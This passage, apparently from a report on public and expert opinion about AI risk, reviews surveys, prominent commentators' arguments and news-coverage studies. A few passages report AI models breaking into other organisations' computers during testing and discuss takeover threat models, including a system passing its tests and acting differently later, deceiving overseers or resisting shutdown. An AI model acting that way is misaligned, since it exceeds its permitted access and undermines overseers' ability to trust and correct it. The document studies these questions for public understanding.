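Members of the public also differ among themselves, and those differences offer some clues about why the public and experts disagree. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. The respondents came from a commercial panel and matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race, but they were not a probability sample. They rated their concern about eight possible outcomes on a scale from 1 to 7. The outcomes included robots that care for the elderly and realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information before an election. The average rating was 4.45, between "moderately concerned" and "concerned", and the fake election photos and audio worried respondents most.

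Using AI seems to be linked much more strongly to supporting its development than to being less concerned about it. After adjusting for differences such as education and income, Palm and colleagues found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT supported AI development more strongly, by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale. They were only 0.26 points less concerned about the eight outcomes.

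Trust in science was also associated with more favourable views of AI. The survey included a question on whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Each step towards faith in science was associated with 0.22 points more support for AI and 0.17 points less concern. The question concerns science's effects on society, and a person can have confidence in those while distrusting the leaders of AI companies. Palm and colleagues cite separate work by Yang and colleagues (2023), who found that trust in scientists was also associated with support for AI.

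Support for AI was also higher among people who would give "the innovators of Silicon Valley" freedom to innovate. Concern was higher among people who wanted scientists to understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications. These results are less informative than they look, because both questions are close to asking what someone thinks of AI. Women were more concerned and less supportive than men, while political party made no clear difference.

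None of this establishes causation. Trying ChatGPT may reassure people, but people who already like AI are also more likely to try it. Chatbot use has spread widely in the United States since 2023 without reducing the share of people who are mostly concerned, which gives some reason to doubt that use does much to reassure them.

### Who gains and who pays

People who expect AI to do great harm are less likely to train for a career in it, so specialists would probably be more optimistic than the public even if working on AI changed nobody's mind. Some people enter the field because they are worried about AI, but they are a minority. Specialists also gain salaries, research funding and status from AI, which gives them a reason to believe that their work does good. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, specialists were about three times as likely as other adults to expect AI to benefit them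 personally.

The German ratings partly fit this account. Researchers thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they saw little risk to their own careers. The public, on average, also thought AI was unlikely to threaten their own professional future, so their dislike of job losses can't come only from fear for their own pay. Many may have been thinking of their children or their town, and some were probably retired.

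In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) report a 2025 survey of 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. When asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public were in favour. The question is a useful test of self-interest because technical knowledge doesn't settle it, but practitioners benefit from a yes. Loakman and Lin point to a potential conflict of interest, since easy access to data speeds up practitioners' well-paid work while many other jobs are under threat. Even so, 64% of the practitioners opposed the practice.

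The same practitioners were more negative about AI than self-interest alone would predict. Among them, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public, and 51% expected a negative effect in the future. Loakman and Lin suggest that some may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Both samples came from email lists, social media and requests to pass the survey on, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented and the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

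Research on chemicals offers a cleaner comparison, because it looks at people with similar expertise and different employers. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences between toxicologists and lay people, but also differences among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reported that industry toxicologists had more favourable attitudes towards chemicals than academic ones. A Canadian survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, found that even toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, gender and worldview. Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain such differences. But they don't show that working in industry changes people's views, because toxicologists who already view chemicals favourably may be more likely to apply to chemical companies.

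### What experts know

Specialists may be more optimistic about AI because they understand it better, but the evidence is mixed. Palm and colleagues cite German research by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits, and an American comparison by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in which graduate students in computing were more positive than the public. However, Brauner and colleagues discuss a study by Lee and colleagues (2024), which found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI riskier.

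The best evidence for the reply may be that researchers are more pessimistic than the public about some risks. In the German survey they were more certain that criminals would misuse AI, and judged it more harshly. They also thought it much more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people (67 for researchers against 13 for the public) and saw more risk in that (62 against 38). Researchers have documented both bias and misuse at length. If they were merely defending their livelihoods, they would have little reason to be more pessimistic than the public about these problems.

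Expertise in AI systems doesn't extend to everything AI will affect, though. A machine learning researcher can judge better than most people whether a model is likely to diagnose cancer well, but whether the savings will reach patients is a question about health policy. Many specialists have also had little contact with the central arguments about loss of control, so their confidence that it won't happen within ten years deserves less weight than their confidence about medical scans.

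Nearly a third of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. General familiarity with computers therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people optimistic about AI. But that group contained only about 64 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Optimism may depend on specific knowledge of AI or on a career in it, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

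One-time surveys can't separate these explanations, because almost everyone with deep knowledge of AI also chose the field and earns a living from it. Researchers could learn more by following students from before they choose a subject until they are working in it. If future AI researchers were already more optimistic at 18, selection would explain much of the gap. Researchers could also teach randomly chosen people how AI works, without giving them a job in it, and measure whether their fears change.

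## How prominent commentators argued for alarm and for optimism

Few people study how AI works, so most learn about its risks from commentators who write and speak for a general audience. The best-known commentators disagreed about how large the danger was, what would count as evidence of it, and which side had to prove its case.

### The case for alarm

On 29 March 2023, while the pause letter was in the news, Time magazine published a far more radical article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been writing about superhuman AI for two decades. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He expected that if anyone built superhuman AI with methods like those used at the time, it would kill everyone on Earth. He argued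 that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that a system that didn't care would use the matter and energy people live on for other purposes.

Yudkowsky also thought that trial and error, which made earlier technologies safe, would not work for superhuman AI. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but he expected that a failure of superhuman AI would kill everyone who could learn from it.

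He therefore wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, with states enforcing it by airstrike if necessary. In the most notorious passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs. This follows from his premise that the alternative is extinction. Anyone sure of that should prefer even a large risk of a war that leaves survivors, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reject the policy without finding a fault in his reasoning.

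Hinton and Bengio were much less certain than Yudkowsky, and their interviews reached people who would never have read him. Hinton often asked how many cases anyone knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. On BBC radio in December 2024 he could name only a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to make possible. The following August, at a conference in Las Vegas, he suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. His comparison is memorable but not conclusive, because voters and shareholders control people more intelligent than themselves all the time, through laws and salaries. The difference in intelligence in those cases is much smaller than the one Hinton had in mind, though.

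Bengio said in 2023 that he felt "lost" when he looked back on his life's work, as Taylor reported. That July he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. His argument for caution, which doesn't depend on that figure, was that experts disagree and nobody can yet show how to make a smarter-than-human system behave well, so it is reckless to carry on as if the optimists were known to be right.

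In September 2025 Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Nate Soares, the institute's president. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training gives a system goals that are only loosely related to what its makers rewarded. Their main example is evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superhuman AI would defeat humanity. They compare the situation to a beginner playing the best chess program, where anyone can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. They propose a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

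The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that evolution is a poor analogy for AI development, because developers can test a system, look inside it and retrain it. He added that slightly wrong goals would not necessarily favour a world without people. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently clever system will pass its tests and act differently later. The disagreement therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour will appear in systems too weak to do irreparable damage.

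In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI's models broke into those of the AI company Hugging Face. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that people had disabled some guardrails in these cases. The incidents support the fear that AI agents will do harm nobody asked for. They also count against the idea that the first serious failure must be the last, because the companies noticed the break-ins and could study them.

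### The case for optimism

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He predicted that AI would give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. He called the fear of extinction a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complained that people who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis.

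The toaster comparison doesn't answer Hinton's argument about subgoals, which doesn't require a system to be alive. The complaint about testing is better, because nobody can run an experiment on whether superhuman AI kills everyone, and a prediction that only human extinction could confirm deserves some suspicion. But researchers can test parts of the prediction, such as whether models deceive their overseers or resist being switched off.

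Andreessen went further in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, writing that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". Delay does have a downside. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a one-year pause would mean 30 million more deaths. If the pause also lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 1% of eight billion people on average, or 80 million. If it lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million and do more harm than good. Both sides could accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a pause would lower the risk, and nobody has measured either.

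Yann LeCun argued for optimism on technical grounds. He told reporters in June 2023 that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", and that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. If a design proved unsafe, Taylor quotes him as saying, "you just don't build it". LeCun has also proposed a system that would predict the results of its possible actions and choose one that achieves its objective without breaking built-in rules. This would give engineers something definite to test, but they would still have to write objectives and rules that capture what people want, which was the pessimists' original concern. His argument also assumes that engineers will recognise an unsafe design and that no competitor will build it anyway. LeCun was relying on machines taking many years to outsmart people, but three years later AI agents were breaking into companies.

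Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) was the most confident of the optimistic texts about how fast AI would advance. He wrote that the take-off had already begun, and expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in the physical world in 2027. His forecast for 2026 was right. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. But he wrote that developers first had to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, and he didn't explain how.

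### Dario Amodei's two kinds of essay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written some of the best-known essays for both sides. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, described what could go right if companies built AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran in millions of copies. Amodei noted that a handful of biological discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for much of medical progress. He added that the same few people often make these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. He took this as a sign that biology is short of talent, and estimated that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

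Amodei explained why he usually talked about risks rather than benefits. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. He also feared that a company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist.

Amodei (2026) turned to AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He blamed "some of the least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 for provoking a backlash by demanding extreme measures in quasi-religious language. By 2026, he wrote, politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, even though real danger had come considerably closer. He still wanted only limited rules until stronger evidence emerged.

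Eight months later, Amodei (2026) had changed his mind and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Yet he maintained that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to doing human psychology with bacteria.

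Alarm and optimism are consistent positions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejected the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This view suits his interests as an AI developer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company of being "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that its rivals would be less responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of worse competitors.

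### AI as an important but ordinary technology

Many critics reject predictions of both catastrophe and utopia. In a June 2023 editorial, Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

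The philosopher Huw Price replied with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalled the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned in vain that cold weather could make its seals fail. For AI he suggested commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is half a million times higher. A single flight is hard to compare with a whole technology, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap that large. Price concluded that dismissing the danger requires far stronger evidence than studying it, and that Nature's editors did not have such evidence.

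His principle works well for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, because giving it attention takes little effort. Price saw no reason why people couldn't care about present and future risks together. The principle is less helpful for judging a measure like Yudkowsky's, because a ban enforced by bombing could itself cause a catastrophe, and even a small chance of that would also have to be taken seriously.

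Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI will change the world, but as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because, however fast AI methods advance, it takes time to build products from them and for people and firms to adopt those products. They expect people to stay mainly in control, with jobs that increasingly consist of supervising AI. If this is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of accidents and attacks.

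They presented this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. Price's principle concerns unlikely disasters, so both views could be right. A person might expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did and still think a 5% chance of something much worse should shape policy. Resilience appeals partly because it would help in either case, though probably not if the disaster were human extinction.

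By November 2026 they put more stress on how fast AI was improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and took seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They charted responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and a changed society. In their view, many AI executives accept the potential and neglect the obstacles, and so do even some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. They argued that others use the obstacles as an excuse to protect existing institutions from any change. The missing quadrant is taking both seriously, which they thought few people do.

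The chart exaggerates how far Kapoor and colleagues are from Amodei, at least on medicine. They link to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the executives' view, but that essay also lists slow experiments, clinical trials and people's habits as limits on what intelligence can achieve. They disagree more sharply with Amodei about research. Amodei thinks AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and those with easily checked answers, where AI improves rapidly. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. Both observations can be true for now, since AI can speed up the checkable parts of research without doing all of it. The planned repeats of the experiment should show how long the gap lasts.

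Other critics object to the vocabulary. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the term was a marketing device from the start, coined in the 1950s for a grant proposal, and that it still lumps together unrelated technologies such as protein folding and chatbots. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, holds that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype both misdirect public concern. Their criticism applies to public debate, where people cite one AI product's success as evidence about another. But the arguments about loss of control concern particular systems that pursue goals, and don't depend on what those systems are called.

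### What the speakers stand to gain

Critics often answer the warnings by asking who profits from them. Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He applied the two names to people who sincerely fear AI and people who exploit that fear (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In his view, the bootleggers include executives who would welcome licences that small competitors can't afford. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

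Nature's editors thought talk of doom helps companies avoid regulation, whereas Andreessen thought it helps them obtain it. Both could be partly right if companies use the warnings to get weak rules of their own design in place of strong ones. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators suspect something similar. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC that existential risk was again crowding out dangers that exist today, such as AI in weapons. Experiments with news headlines can test whether people's attention shifts in this way.

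The behaviour of the largest companies counts against the theory that doom is a sales pitch. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* points out that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismissed or played down extinction, although they had as much to sell as anyone. The warnings came from the specialised firms, and some of those warnings predate the products. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a blog post that Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can hardly have invented this fear to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later.

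Almost everyone in the debate has something to gain. Andreessen's firm profits when AI companies grow. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025, then founded a company to build the kind of AI he had been recommending. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably helps it hire researchers who worry about safety. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute that depends on donations, and philanthropists fund LawZero, the safety organisation that Bengio started in 2025. Among the sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues described the missing quadrant in the post that launched their non-profit, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, announced a book on that theme. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *AI Risks* (2023), warned lawmakers to look for the subtext when such factions present their own outlook as the only enlightened one.

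Looking for a motive is sensible, but a motive doesn't make an argument wrong. If a pause would lead to deaths, as Andreessen argues, that is true whatever he has invested in. Price advises institutions to ignore attacks on a whistleblower's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. That exception matters here because some claims have to be taken on trust. A reader can check the reasoning in Amodei's essays, but not his statement that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anybody's p(doom) is also a private judgement that readers can't check. Incentives are a reason to discount this kind of testimony, or to ask for outside evaluators who can confirm it.

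The media scholar Dave Karpf makes a better argument from the incentive in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A reader could accept all of Amodei's warning and still share this objection, which is about who should write the rules.

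### Did company leaders soften their warnings in 2026?

In spring 2026, several news organisations reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were retreating from their own predictions. In April, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their language while some were facing personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). In May, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* also reported new remarks by Amodei, who had warned a year earlier that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He now said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and become ten times as productive.

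Amodei's remark is less of a retreat than it sounds. A worker who spends the whole day on the remaining tenth of the job can produce ten times as much. But the employer keeps every worker only if customers want ten times as much. If they want five times as much, half the jobs go. Around the same time, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) presented this as a sign that the company was reinforcing its warnings. A month later, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) listed Amodei among those who had softened their rhetoric.

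Journalists linked the change of tone to the two companies' planned share listings. eNCA's *AI chiefs walk back job apocalypse warnings* noted that the listings would need broad support from investors. But Altman, at least, may simply have been admitting that his forecast was wrong, since the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no major shifts so far in the jobs most exposed to AI. His remarks fit both explanations, and we can't tell from them alone which is right.

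The softening also concerned jobs, not survival. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Amodei published his call to slow down a few days later, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis backed it within nine hours. Anthropic reportedly hoped to go public weeks later, as early as mid-October. Axios found that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

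Commentators used the same share sale to explain why the executives had become reassuring in May and alarming in September, so neither change in tone can test that explanation. What a company gives up is more informative than its tone. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026, which is a real sacrifice if safety was the true reason. Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators permanent access, but Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that the limits on speed Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their plan was a bid for regulatory capture. His challenge is a little unfair, since a company that slows down alone may achieve nothing except losing its lead,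 but it does offer a way to test the companies' motives.

### Whom people follow when experts disagree

People who can't judge the arguments may base their opinion on an elite cue, a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent figure. The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that people receive a message if they pay enough attention, accept it unless they can see that it conflicts with their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters from whichever accepted messages come to mind first.

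The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. Suppose close followers of the news have a 90% chance of receiving a warning but only a 20% chance of accepting it, because they know the counterarguments. The warning would change the minds of 18% of them. For people who follow the news casually, the chances might be 50% and 60%, so it would persuade 30%. For those who ignore the news, the chances might be 10% and 90%, so it would persuade 9%.

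Zaller expects public opinion to follow leaders when they agree, especially among people who pay attention to politics. When leaders split along lines the public recognises, he expects attentive people to split too. His main example is the Vietnam War. In 1964 most politicians in both parties supported the war, and both liberal and conservative Americans were more likely to support it the more attention they paid to politics. By 1970 politicians had divided, and the most attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still backed it.

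The dispute between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun fits neither pattern. They disagreed completely, but none of them stood for a party, a religion or a class, so voters couldn't tell which scientist was on their side. In this case, Zaller's model predicts that people will accept some of both messages and give answers that depend on what they heard last. The large share of Americans who feel equally concerned and excited fits that prediction, as does the lack of a clear party difference in the 2024 survey by Palm and colleagues. Pew's 2023 figures also don't suggest that the public was following a consensus, since concern rose no faster among people who had heard a lot about AI. This is only indirect evidence, because people can feel ambivalent about a new technology without being influenced by scientists.

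Jedlička argues that competing interpretations of AI can turn into coalitions and policy demands. By September 2026, politicians were giving the public clearer, opposing signals. President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a hoax, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence. If Zaller is right and such signals persist, attentive Republicans and Democrats should begin to disagree about existential risk more than inattentive ones do.

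Whether a speaker stands to gain may also affect how persuasive a warning is, regardless of party. In a 1966 study by the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded people much more when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones, presumably because he had nothing to gain from it. Hinton, who left his job before he spoke, may have had the same advantage, while company chiefs, whom most Americans distrust, may lack it. Experiments of this kind are still rare for AI. A good one would give randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to Hinton, Altman, a senator or nobody. Until someone runs it on a large sample, it will be hard to tell how much of Hinton's influence came from his argument rather than his resignation.

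## News headlines and what reading them changes

Most people who heard of Hinton's warning read about it in a headline. The Columbia Journalism Review listed some of the more dramatic headlines about chatbots, including one in which the "Godfather of AI" said AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it. The list doesn't show whether such headlines were typical. Researchers have since studied large collections of articles to find out how often the news presented AI as a danger and which dangers it described.

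### How much of the news was about catastrophe

*‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. "Impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines (37%). Another 26% explained what a product was or did, 13% described something useful, and 11% reported errors or abuses. The rest included jokes and journalists' experiments, such as using ChatGPT as a secretary for a week.

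Headlines about danger were almost three times as common as headlines about usefulness, but not all of them were about extinction. A Daily Mail headline warned that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk, while one in the Independent quoted Elon Musk on the danger of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins did not count existential risk separately from other dangers, so at most 37% of the headlines, and perhaps far fewer, were about existential risk. They also stopped collecting headlines on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, and so missed most of its coverage.

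A different search suggests that the share was small. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". British newspapers had printed only about 200 such articles since 2007, less than a third of the number of AI headlines that Roe and Perkins found in five months. Her search would have missed articles that described the end of humanity in plainer words, so the real number must be higher. She also describes how the subject took off in spring 2023 and had become a major talking point by the end of May.

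The tone of AI news changed after the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from the six months before and after the release, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other labels.

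The number of articles about AI changed far more than the share that used some language of danger. Ryazanov and colleagues found an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 a month after it. Articles with some language of danger rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380, and would have risen to almost 320 even if their share had stayed the same. A regular reader saw many more alarming stories about AI in 2023 mainly because there were more stories about AI. The growth may look larger than it was, since the team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

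Two annotators also read 400 of the sentences about danger. Before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, while in others it was neutral or helped against a threat. Afterwards, the share in which AI was the source was about two-thirds. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to concrete abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. Broad or unspecified threats came second, rising from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of those sentences probably alluded to extinction, but phrases like "the dangers of AI" are too vague to tell.

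Catastrophe looks even less prominent in a study covering a longer period. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles published by news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. The category for AI safety and failures includes loss of control, but also ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. It appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that reported a negative effect and in 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest share in any of the six countries.

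Only two in five articles reported any negative effect, so at most about 8% of the AI coverage in this sample could have featured loss of control. Stories about terrorists using AI to build biological weapons would be categorized as misuse instead, but Allaham and colleagues mention very few. A more serious limitation is that they could retrieve less than a fifth of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. Paywalled newspapers may have covered the subject differently.

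### Differences between countries and between outlets

Newspapers in the six countries stressed different harms. South African articles were the most likely to report economic, social or environmental damage (44.6%) and Israeli ones the least (25.1%). Misuse, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. Discrimination and toxic content were most common in Israeli and South African articles. Allaham and colleagues tentatively link this to those countries' histories and conflicts.

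American outlets also differed by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets reported economic, social and environmental damage less often (25.7% against 36.7%). The two sides could also make opposite complaints within the same category, with outlets on the right reporting that AI favoured left-wing news sources and those on the left reporting that it spread far-right content.

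Right-wing outlets writing about AI safety and failures focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets focused on systems that don't work reliably. Allaham and colleagues base this on examples, not a count, and only about 460 of the articles came from outlets they classed as right-wing. If the pattern is real, readers on the right may have seen warnings about extinction on their news sites and later heard President Trump dismiss the risk to humanity as a hoax. Roe and Perkins found few differences between left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers in Britain.

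### A slow change in tone

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets over seven years. It used software that scores a text by the words in it. One score measured how positive or negative the language was overall, and the other compared hopeful with fearful words about the future.

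Paluch had predicted that both scores would rise. Language about the future did become more hopeful, by 0.026 standard deviations a year, but the overall tone became more negative by 0.031. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one article and the average, so these changes are tiny. A randomly chosen article from 2024 would have a more negative tone than one from 2018 about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Centrist outlets accounted for most of the growth in hopeful language.

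Paluch found that, across all outlets together, the release of ChatGPT made no clear difference to either trend in the following month. Ryazanov and colleagues found a marked shift towards danger, but both results can be right. Paluch looked at a single month and at the general tone of each article, which can stay the same if a journalist adds both a new danger and a new use. He also searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so he missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT or "generative AI", and there must have been many of these after 2022. Counting hopeful and fearful words also can't distinguish a threat to jobs from a threat to humanity.

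Some coverage was favorable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts from 2022 to 2024 about chatbots and similar models in health. They were generally positive and became more so. When they mentioned a risk, it was usually that the information might be wrong. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from several pieces of research that AI coverage as a whole is "anything but dominated by negative angles" and that the industry leads it.

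Existential risk was one of the main AI stories for some weeks in 2023, but it did not dominate the news about AI. It may have seemed to dominate because of who was speaking. Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles quoted people and mentioned leaders more often after ChatGPT's release. They also cite earlier research in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space that British and American media gave to such experts. A press that relies on a few famous scientists will report a warning from Hinton very widely, even if most specialists are more optimistic. The coverage also made memorable comparisons. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

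### The distraction hypothesis

Critics such as Nature's editors feared that stories about extinction would do harm even if they made up a minority of coverage. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms. The Reuters Institute cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that journalism about an "AI panic" diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and the energy and water that AI consumes.

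Warnings about extinction could displace concern about AI's present harms, either in news coverage or in readers' minds. A newspaper has limited space, so a story about extinction may push out one about a biased hiring system. But a reader who starts to worry about extinction can still worry about fraud, and the two worries might even reinforce each other if a frightening story makes AI seem more dangerous in general.

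For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024 to test how headlines affect readers, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

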